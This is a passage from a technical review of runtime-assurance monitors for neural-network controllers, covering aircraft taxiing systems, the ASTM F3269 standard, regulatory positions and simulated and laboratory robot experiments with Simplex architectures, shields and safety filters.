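The team deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one on only morning images and ran it at 16:00, first without the monitors to show the effect of the defect, then with them. In the second run, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

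Cofer's team trained another network on afternoon images only and ran it at noon. The monitors issued commands to slow and to halt the aircraft, based on the predicted cross-track error. The team shows this network only with the monitors switched on, so we can't tell from the run whether the aircraft would have left the runway without them.

These runs show that the mechanism works when the network is faulty and the monitors are sound. There are too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

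DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests of several teams' methods in a simulator and on a small aircraft. In the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. It also detected when the camera feed was noisy or obscured, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA does not report the number of trials, missed detections or false alarms.

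### Where the network's error grows

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu mapped the failures of a similar centreline tracker in much more detail. They ran it in the X-Plane simulator with a statistical program that used the results so far to choose each new test, concentrating on the border between success and failure. This saved a lot of time, because each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes.

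In the first tests, the aircraft started from scattered positions and headings at 9:00 in clear weather. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. With the 40-foot limit, starts to the left of the line succeeded much more often than starts to the right. The success rate depends heavily on the chosen limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a taxiway limit of 8 m (26 feet), which hardly any of these runs would have met.

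The time of day mattered just as much. With the 40-foot limit, He and colleagues found the success rate satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a follow-up study by He and Schumann, attributes this to the network's training images, which all came from 9:00. Earlier in the morning, the images are darker. In the afternoon, the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway in view of the camera, and the system "effectively stops working".

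Their monitor deals with this by allowing the tracker to run only between 9:00 and 14:30. The rule takes little computation and needs no image analysis, but the permitted period seems too long. He and Schumann put the drop in performance at 14:00, half an hour before the cut-off, and in the earlier study the satisfactory period ended at 13:00. The rule also uses the time of day as a proxy for the sun's angle, so the shadow could appear at a different time in another season or on a runway that points in another direction.

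The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens by blacking out a small square of the image. This made little difference in most places, but it could make the tracker fail if the square was near the horizon or in an area close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore compares the position of any blockage with a map of the sensitive areas. When dirt covers one of them, He and Schumann's monitor switches to a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. This departs from the Simplex design, because the replacement is also an unverified network. The evidence for its safety comes from simulation.

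Rules like these also lack one of the main advantages of runtime assurance, which is that the monitor can stay the same when developers retrain the network. He et al. note that the sensitive areas depend strongly on how the developers trained the network. After retraining, engineers would have to map those areas again and probably reset the permitted hours too. The position monitors in the Collins design would need no changes.

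Some of the other NASA rules depend on the network's own outputs. One raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, the top speed that He and colleagues allow, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off would drift 8.7 m in that time. An aircraft that started on the centreline would still be inside the 40-foot (12.2 m) limit, but one that started 4 m out would have crossed it. The alarm also never sounds if the network wrongly reports a heading error of zero. Further rules flag outputs that freeze or jump, which would catch some of these faults but not a steady, plausible error.

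The two studies are strong evidence about where this network fails in simulation, but weak evidence about the monitor's performance, because neither measures how many bad runs the monitor stopped or how many good runs it interrupted.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. In one common design, a second network learns to compress the training images and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a set threshold. A confidence monitor has a similar purpose but may use other evidence. Cofer mentions patterns of activity inside the monitored network that tend to accompany poor performance.

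Unfamiliar images are not always dangerous. NASA's tracker was trained only on images from 9:00, yet it did better around noon than in the morning. It stopped working in the afternoon shadow. The same square of dirt was harmless in one part of the picture and serious in another. A detector that scores the overall difference from the training images cannot easily separate these cases. A strict threshold stops safe runs, while a loose one may miss a small patch of dirt in the wrong place.

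A detector that checks one image a second and wrongly rejects 1% of familiar ones will produce about two false alarms in a three-minute run. Designers can require an alarm to persist before the system reacts, as He and Schumann do with many of their rules, but the aircraft keeps moving while the system waits.

A geometric check gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every possible image. Suppose the monitor's position estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m, and the brakes are at least as good as the designers assumed. If the predicted stopping point is more than 2 m inside the limit, the aircraft can stop safely, whatever caused the network's error.

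The guarantee for a statistical detector is a miss rate measured on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. If the detector caught all of 300 examples, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, but only for the same kinds of shift in the same proportions. This result is little evidence about kinds of shift that nobody thought to include, which are the ones for which an operator most needs the detector. The geometric check also relies on an estimate, the bound on GPS error, but engineers can study the errors of one position sensor far more thoroughly than they can list the ways a runway might look strange.

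The Collins design reflects this difference by using its confidence monitor only to help decide when the aircraft may resume normal operation after an order to slow or halt. If the monitor fails to flag an unfamiliar image, the aircraft may speed up too soon, but the position monitors can still stop it.

### A monitor that uses only the network's outputs

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to get a firm guarantee without a second position sensor. Their simplified model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips, and the aircraft can point left, straight ahead or right. The controller can tell the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. An algorithm then found which sequences of network outputs could lead the modelled aircraft off the taxiway or turn it by more than 35 degrees. The monitor intervenes when the next output would complete such a sequence.

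For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand strip, pointing straight ahead, and the network outputs the left-hand strip, the controller would turn right and leave the taxiway, so the monitor intervenes. If the network outputs the centre strip instead, it is still wrong, but the controller would go straight on, so the monitor does not intervene.

The monitor can track the aircraft's position because, in the model, the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one effect. In the simplest version, the monitor has seven internal states, one for each safe combination of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach. This is dead reckoning, or working out a position from a known start and the movements since. The guarantee therefore holds for any image and any network, but only if the real aircraft moves as the model does. A crosswind that pushed the aircraft sideways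 would break the guarantee, and the monitor could not detect it.

The team also estimated how likely this monitor was to intervene. They measured the error rates of two versions of the network on 11,108 images and used them as probabilities in the model. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never broke either safety rule. The chance of at least one intervention approached certainty as the runs grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

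That result is less serious than it sounds, because any fixed chance of an alarm per step adds up in this way. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 steps is 63%. The alarms still matter on a runway, where every needless stop is a hazard. If a change in the light made the network less accurate, the first alarm would come sooner. In the model, such a distribution shift shortens the aircraft's useful running time but does not make it less safe.

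### Causes that affect several monitors at once

Using several different monitors can guard against a faulty sensor, but causes that disable all of them at once matter far more than the quality of each monitor. If three monitors each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. If a single cause also disables all three 0.1% of the time, the combined rate rises to about one in a thousand.

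The Collins monitors benefit from using different kinds of sensor. A shadow on the runway does not affect GPS or an accelerometer, so both keep working in the conditions where NASA's tracker failed. The computer-vision monitor offers less protection. Păsăreanu and colleagues list skid marks, poor lighting and bad weather as reasons a centreline may be hard to see, and all of these can affect conventional image processing as well as a neural network.

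Resets can also spread an error from one monitor to another. Suppose the computer-vision monitor mistakes a marking 3 m to one side for the centreline and resets the GPS monitor to match. If GPS reception then fails, the inertial monitor may start from the same wrong position, and all three would then agree despite being wrong by 3 m. An error in the runway database could similarly affect more than one monitor.

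The selector lets the monitor with the highest confidence determine what the aircraft does, rather than taking a vote. Cofer presents the diverse monitors as a way to maximise availability, so that a usable estimate exists even when one source drops out. However, a monitor can have high confidence and still be wrong, for example when a GPS receiver picks up a false signal.

Losing several sensors at once is less dangerous than receiving wrong readings that agree with one another. If someone jams GPS while low sun hides the line, only the inertial monitor remains. Its uncertainty grows, and the contingency manager can halt the aircraft before the estimate becomes useless. When wrong readings agree, nothing prompts the system to stop, and no selector can choose correctly if a safe position and an unsafe one produce the same readings. Cofer's runs test neither problem, because the fault was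 in the network.

Adding cameras helps with only some causes of poor images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown, using one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Dirt on one lens would leave the other two clear, but fog or snow could affect all three. Designers also have little to help them choose between such arrangements, because the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects safety, as Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*.

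### The ASTM standard

The taxiing demonstration followed ASTM F3269, a standard that first appeared in 2017. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, applies to any "complex function", including machine learning, that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. It requires a Simplex architecture with an added input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the backup controller use it. The designer sets an outer limit that the system must never cross and an inner one that triggers the backup, similar to Safeguard's hard and terminate boundaries.

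The most demanding requirement is that the system may operate only in conditions where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one backup controller can keep the aircraft safe. The designer works out these conditions for each monitor and each backup, using evidence from before the system enters service.

A position monitor can meet this requirement fairly directly, because engineers can state its coverage in terms of speed, position and GPS quality. For an out-of-distribution detector, they would have to list the images on which it is sure to detect a failure, which is about as hard as specifying the original network.

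The input checks have the same limitation. The standard's example is a compass reading, which must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. A picture of a runway with a shadow across it would pass any such range check because every pixel has a permitted value. Consistency checks that compare several sensors are more useful, and the standard requires them. A check that rejected any sudden 3 m jump in position, for instance, could have stopped the false reset described above.

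ASTM allows several monitors that use different methods if another component settles their disagreements. It also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function. Under that advice, a developer who knows that a network fails every afternoon should retrain it as well as monitor it.

### What regulators accept

According to Cofer, the standard aims to get the FAA to agree that the monitors are sufficient. An operator could then change the learned component without having the whole aircraft certified again. The FAA had not yet agreed to this when ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, which states that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

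In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA acknowledged that the industry still lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, and that designers had to develop their own and coordinate them with the agency. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and distinguished systems whose training has finished from those that keep learning in service. The two kinds will need different methods. Slides by the FAA (2024) list runtime assurance under supporting research.

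Research published in 2026 did not close the gap. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses runtime assurance among other techniques and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. In work sponsored by the FAA, Paul and colleagues examine a different route that the FAA and NASA are considering. The developer would argue that a system's specification captures what people need, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues state that their report is not FAA policy.

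The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives runtime monitoring a supporting role in its 2021 guidance, which covers the lowest of its AI levels. He and Schumann explain that an applicant must first produce evidence about the training data, the learning process and how well the network generalises, then decide whether that evidence is sufficient or the system needs further measures to reduce the risk, such as a runtime monitor. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) reports that EASA expected to finish guidance for advanced automation at the end of 2025.

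An international committee has been working since 2019 on guidelines for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. By August 2025 it had published two preparatory documents, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A company that wants to retrain its taxiing network every few weeks can use a monitor to support its safety case, but it cannot yet assume that regulators will accept the monitor in place of evidence about each new network.

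## Learned robot controllers under monitors, in simulation and in the laboratory

The taxiing monitors supervised networks that were already trained. Researchers working in simulation or with small robots can also run thousands of trials and let a policy learn from the monitor's interventions. Most of their policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their experiments show how a monitor changes the policy it supervises, which the aircraft tests could not do.

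### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

In the original Simplex systems, a primary controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed switched off until a person re-enabled it. A robot that works alone needs a way to resume its task, and a learned policy that got control back unchanged would probably repeat its mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems by keeping the policy running in the background after the backup takes over. At each step, the software simulates the policy's command, so the real robot never carries out the bad ones. The policy receives a large negative reward if the command would have taken the robot out of the recoverable set and an ordinary performance reward if not, and is then updated.

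Control returns to the policy when the system meets a reverse-switching condition. Phan and colleagues require that the monitor would not immediately reject a command in any state that meets it. Beyond that, the choice of condition doesn't affect safety, because the monitor goes on checking every command. It does affect how often control passes back and forth. They offer two versions:

- simulate the policy for a fixed number of steps, and return control if the monitor would not reject any of its commands;
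- return control once the system is a set distance from the point where the monitor would switch.

SOTER, a 2019 framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, uses a stricter condition. It returns control only if the system would stay safe for the next two steps whatever the controller did. Phan and colleagues point out that this keeps the backup in control for longer, because the condition ignores what the controller is likely to do.

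Their simulated ground rover, which uses the distance version, drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The designers add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for the gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It brakes, picks a safe direction at random and drives that way until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps, so the monitor does not immediately take control away again.

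The team ran this system from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs and drove for about 71,000 steps, and each step produced one update to the policy. The team then tested the policy without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. It reached the target in 970 runs, up from 865 before retraining, and proposed an unrecoverable command in 8, down from 100. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that the policy handled badly.

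Eight failures in 1,000 is still far too many for a policy to run without a monitor. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller with a different layout.

The second test was an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The backup controller cannot remove insulin already delivered and can only turn the pump off, so the monitor must predict whether glucose will fall too low even with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the policy. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the policy alone, the original version proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs and the retrained version in none.

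This result depends on the simulated patient. Phan and colleagues explain that a policy may perform badly because the real patient differs from the model used in training. But the monitor also uses a model of the patient to determine which doses are recoverable. If that model is wrong, the monitor may approve a dangerous dose, and the retraining will reward the policy for proposing it. They leave such differences to future work.

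### Two unverified controllers and a stored plan

Neural Simplex still needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, which is hard to provide for several fast vehicles at once. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking the backup's plans during operation.

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
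2. The backup controller produces a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and then brings the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan and checks that it would keep the system safe forever, with the last command repeating once the plan runs out.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
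5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. Its stored plan might be to drive on for one step, then brake and remain stopped. After the first step, only the braking part is left. If the next plan fails the check, the robot brakes.

The safety proof is by induction. It assumes that the monitor's check is correct and that the system starts with a safe stored plan. At each step, the monitor either keeps the stored plan, which is safe from the current state, or replaces it with another safe plan. The system then carries out the plan's first command. The remaining commands are safe from the new state because the check covered the whole plan. The next step therefore also starts with a safe stored plan, so the system never enters the forbidden region.

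This argument does not require either controller to be correct. In the standard Simplex proof, the recoverable set guarantees that a safe action always exists. Here the stored plan guarantees this, so the proof must instead show that the model and the check are correct.

The word "forever" is an important part of the definition. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) lists Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the backup can recover from every safe state. That caveat would be right for a monitor that checked plans only over a limited time, but the proof by Mehmood and colleagues requires every plan to end in a permanently safe state. For vehicles that keep moving, the team used geometry to show permanent safety, since vehicles that travel straight and are moving apart will not collide later.

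The researchers tested the design in simulation on robots that start evenly spaced around a circle and have to swap sides. To make the controllers unreliable, the researchers cut short the calculations that each one uses to choose its commands. With seven robots, the backup once produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan took the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

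The second test used a detailed flight model of the F-16. The primary controller flew each aircraft straight across a circle, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The table compares the smallest separations when the networks acted directly and when the monitor checked their plans against a 1,500-foot limit.

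| Aircraft | Networks alone | With checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Besides improving safety, the monitor let the four aircraft stay much closer to their direct routes. The networks alone pushed them more than 5,000 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the checked plans produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

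A margin of half a foot is safe only in a simulation that predicts the aircraft's motion exactly. In practice, protection would come from setting the limit well above 500 feet, the distance that counts as a near collision. The monitor also plans for all the aircraft together, so the proof would not cover an aircraft that did not follow its part of the plan.

Computing time is another obstacle. On the team's laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds, but the monitor had to choose a command every two seconds. Faster code or more processors would help. If a check runs late, switching to the stored plan keeps the aircraft safe but overrides the primary controller even if its command was safe. Checks for the seven robots took only about two milliseconds, even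 when allowing for disturbances.

### What a policy learns from being corrected

A monitor can also act throughout a policy's training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* for systems that engineers can describe with a finite list of states. Before training, software solves a game in which the environment moves, the controller replies, and the controller wins if it never breaks the safety rule. The states from which it can always win correspond to the recoverable set, except that they don't depend on one particular backup. The resulting "shield" blocks only actions that could take the system out of those states. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it.

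Shields can enforce rules about sequences of events as well as places, such as a rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The guarantee holds whatever the learning algorithm, provided that a simplified model of the environment allows for everything the real one might do. Such a model is harder to build for a robot that moves continuously.

When a monitor replaces an action during training, the designer has to choose what the learning algorithm records. Phan and colleagues compared two options on a simulated inverted pendulum. In the first, the algorithm learned from the safe action that a backup controller substituted. In the second, it learned from the policy's original action, with a penalty, and the backup then ended the run safely. The team tested the policies from 1,000 starting points and stopped each run at the first unrecoverable action. Policies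 trained on replacements failed in every run, after about 15 of the 500 steps, while those trained with penalties never failed. Training on replacements alone had given the policies no evidence that their own choices were bad.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the effect on the Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. Their safety filter simulates a short stretch of flight and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. They made three changes to ordinary training: they left the filter on, started each run from a state that the filter could keep safe, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter made a correction. The penalty is

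α × (size of the correction)²,

where α sets its weight. A small correction therefore costs little, while a command that the filter has to change drastically costs a lot. This tells the policy that a command was dangerous before the drone has broken any limit.

In the main simulation, the drone followed a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. A perfect flight would score 250. The table gives the average scores after training, with the filter on and off.

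| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy trained with no filter and no penalty lost 22 points when the team switched the filter on. Some of this loss was unavoidable because part of the figure of eight lay outside the limits. But a policy trained with the filter scored 214 under the same limits, so monitor-induced shift probably caused about 14 of the 22 points lost. This shift, which also hurt the filtered robot arms, occurs when the filter's corrections lead to situations that the policy has not learned to handle.

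The policies trained with the filter and a small penalty, by contrast, learned to rely on the filter's corrections. With α at 1, the average score fell from 214 to 31 when the team removed the filter. A larger penalty prevented most of this dependence, and with α at 10 the average score was the same with or without the filter. Even so, every training method produced policies that broke the limits when they flew without the filter.

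### Training violations and real flights

Training with the filter greatly reduced how often the simulated drone broke its limits. In the simulation the team built to prepare for real flights, the drone broke a limit in 47.7% of steps under ordinary training and 14.3% when training added a fixed penalty for each violation. With the filter and α at 10, it did so in 2.7% of steps, a 17-fold cut from ordinary training and a five-fold cut from the penalty method. The results varied widely between runs, so the five-fold figure in particular is uncertain. With α at 1, the setting that scored best in the real flights, the drone broke a limit in 6.3% of training steps.

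The team then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for ordinary training and 312 for ordinary training with a fixed penalty for violations. Training with the filter therefore gave a clear advantage over training that ignored the limits, but very little over the simple penalty. The highest-scoring policy also changed its commands 39% more sharply than the one trained with the penalty. The better reason to train with the filter is safety during training, especially on a real machine.

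The filter's guarantee was weaker on the real drone than in theory. The guarantee requires the filter to allow for the largest difference between the model and the actual motion. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.127 but set the filter to allow for only 0.052, because the measurements contained many outliers. They also let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution. These choices are sensible for a laboratory drone, but they make it possible for the drone to cross the boundary. The team reports scores and smoothness for the real flights, but not how often the drones broke their limits.

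### How general is the dependence?

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, varying the task, the type of monitor, the learning algorithm and how the monitor's corrections were used in training. They used ten random seeds for each combination and tested every policy 100 times, with and without its monitor. They concluded that a policy trained with a monitor always risks becoming dependent on it. They also found that simplex monitors with a recoverable set defined in advance suited learning best, and that a well-designed reward remained essential.

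The comparison by Hamilton and colleagues is also useful because they had found serious faults in earlier comparisons. Some studies gave the ordinary policies harder starting conditions, or tuned only the safe method. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Two other studies support training with the monitor if it will stay on afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that policies trained under a shield outperformed policies given one only after training. A policy trained without the shield may learn a strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with the monitor and its penalty disabled, the waits fell from 0.31 to 0.17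 seconds and the system strayed further from its target state.

A policy's dependence on the monitor can do harm only when the monitor fails, for example because a sensor breaks. A policy that has learned to stay away from the limit may then remain safe for a while, but a dependent one may cross it almost at once. Engineers who count the policy as a second layer of protection should therefore test it in simulation with the monitor off.

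### How long the primary controller stays in charge

Mehmood and colleagues prove that their monitor never interferes if every command from the primary controller is recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real systems do not fully meet these conditions, so the choice of switching rule affects how much work the primary controller can do.

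One common rule is to simulate the primary controller and switch controllers if the predicted path enters the forbidden region. Miller and colleagues show that this rule is unsafe, because the switch may come only after the system has left the recoverable set. Simulating further ahead can delay this problem but does not remove it.

Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but sometimes stricter than necessary. A skilled policy might steer round an obstacle when the robot is moving too fast for a backup that only brakes to stop in time. A monitor with that backup could allow the manoeuvre only by relying on the policy to complete the turn. The safety case would then depend on the policy's behaviour, and retraining could invalidate it.

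Miller and colleagues tried to find a better compromise by training the switch itself. The switch earns a reward for each step in which the primary controller is in charge and a penalty for entering the forbidden region. Rewards t steps in the future count for only γ^t of their value, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the largest reward per step is r, the total can never exceed r/(1 − γ). The team set the penalty to

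r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of possible states. A fixed switching rule that ever enters the forbidden region does so before step n. Even after discounting, the penalty is then larger than all the rewards together. Unsafe rules therefore score below zero and safe ones do not, so the best rule is safe if any safe rule exists. In practice, the team replaced n with the length of a run. With γ at 0.995, a reward of 1 and a run of 400 steps, the rewards can add up to 200 at most, and the penalty is about 1,500.

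The proof covers the best possible switching rule, but training only approximates that rule, so the team tested the trained networks and chose among those that had stayed safe. They compared the learned switch with one based on reachability, which calculates all the states the system might reach and switches if any of them is unsafe. The primary controllers in these simulations were conventional, so only the switch was learned. The table shows the share of time the primary controller was in control, averaged over 100 random runs of each scenario.

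| Scenario | Reachability switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 20% | 65% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 7% | 57% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft following a leader near obstacles | 48% | 89% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 54% | 47% |

Neither switch allowed a safety violation in 100 runs per scenario, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The learned switch gave the primary controller much more time in three scenarios and less in the other two, so learning did not always find the best rule. But the learned switch was much faster. For the four aircraft, it took about 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with almost 900 for the reachability calculation.

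The learned switch is a neural network with at least half a million parameters, so using it as the monitor gives up the main advantage of runtime assurance, which is a safety component small enough to verify. An engineer could place a verified check behind it, but that check would take away some of the extra freedom that made the learned switch attractive.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone following a path inside a geofence. Random winds blew it outside the fence in about a quarter of flights. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute. To decide whether to trigger the backup, they chose a switch that people can inspect. It used a weighted sum of the drone's speed, its distance from the fence and the wind speed, with learned weights.

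Training was difficult because opening the parachute ends the flight. Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, and even a 1% chance of opening the parachute at each step would end more than 99% of flights within 500 steps. The team therefore started with data from a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the fence. With the trained switch, the drone left the geofence less often than under that rule, for the same number of parachute openings. The geofence is still not a hard boundary, because the reward penalizes exits but weighs them against needless openings. Lazarus and colleagues do not prove that the drone always stays inside.

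### Deliberate faults on a real robot

A study of a parcel-delivery robot shows how a switching rule can be safe in its model but fail on the real machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, required the robot to stay within 1 m of a planned path. They calculated the recoverable sets of a slow and a fast backup controller in advance for different bends. During operation, the monitor combined the sets for the bends just ahead, which gave the primary controller more freedom than a single set that had to cover every possible bend.

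The team tested the monitor by injecting faults into the primary controller. In simulation, they reversed its steering for three seconds. The monitor predicted where the robot would be after a chosen time and switched controllers if that position lay outside the recoverable set. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in each set of tests.

| Prediction time | Idealised model | Physics simulator, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
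|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

In the idealised model, predicting one control step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, but the real robot strayed more than 11 m with the same setting. The model assumes the robot turns as soon as it receives a command, and it leaves out wheel slip, delays and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for these effects. But the team found the necessary prediction time by trial and error, so the original proof no longer explains why the real robot stays within 1 m.

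The attempt to reduce caution also led to violations on the real robot. In the idealised model, having both backups available let the robot get an average of 0.44 m from the path before the monitor intervened, compared with about 0.40 m for either backup alone. On the real robot, with a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, each backup alone kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup.

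Finally, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network as the primary controller. They trained it by behaviour cloning, in which the network learned to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. On three runs along an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Apart from the start and end of each run, the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second. The network drove well, so these runs tested the monitor much less severely than the injected faults did. The team used a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, although only 0.75 seconds had kept every combination within the limit in the circular tests.

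### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still skip a required stop or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor's check to cover such failures. Before the simulated car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe, enter a restricted region or lose the ability to pass its checkpoints and reach its goal with the remaining fuel. The backup then follows the lane and slows down.

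The team injected faults into the route commands in 108 simulated drives for each method. The car completed its mission in 44% of drives both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, and in 73% with the mission check. In another test, of 36 drives per method, a learned policy supplied the commands. It succeeded in 28% of drives alone, 25% with the driving-safety monitor and 75% with the mission check.

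The mission check was less intrusive when it predicted more steps ahead. With one step, the monitor used the backup about 17 times per drive and the car completed 52% of its missions. With four steps, it used the backup about five times per drive and the car completed 72%. Predicting beyond four steps helped almost no further. In drives without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted, but these figures seem to come from only a few drives.

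The result is weak as protection for a forbidden region. The car violated a restricted region in 15% of drives, down from 31%. Tsai and Hariri found that the backup had taken over in all 30 failed missions but could not save them. In 24 of these missions, the car also broke a driving-safety limit.

The design helps explain these failures, because the monitor simulates the proposed command but doesn't check whether the backup could recover afterwards. Miller and colleagues identified the same weakness in simple look-ahead rules. A recoverable set for this task would contain only states from which the backup could still finish the mission. The backup would have to plan a new route, because a car that only slows down in its lane cannot go back to a checkpoint it has missed.

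## When a gate's guarantee survives a change of policy

In the robot experiments, researchers retrained policies repeatedly behind the same monitor. Developers who do this assume that the monitor's guarantee also covers the new policy, even if it is worse than the old one or under an attacker's control. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when that assumption is correct. They study gates, which are monitors that admit or reject each proposed action before the system carries it out. Their paper is a draft, labelled version 0.5, and contains definitions and proofs but no experiments.

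### What retrying does to an error rate

An action is viable if it keeps the system in the recoverable set, and bad otherwise. Many gates test each proposed action separately, for example by scoring it with a learned network or simulating it with random disturbances. Such a test might admit a bad action with probability 0.05.

When the gate rejects an action, the policy usually proposes another. If the policy makes k bad proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

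1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The policy doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. It only has to keep trying different actions.

Retrying does not always have this effect. In Wan and colleagues' example, each action depends on a different quantity, which the gate measures with its own noise, so every try is a fresh chance of error. If all the tests use the same reading, they are all right or all wrong, and retrying does not raise the risk. If the errors never coincide, their probabilities add up, and one of 20 bad proposals is certain to pass. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume this worst case. To keep the total risk at 0.05 over 50 tries, each test would need an error rate of 0.001, and something would have to stop the policy after the fiftieth try.

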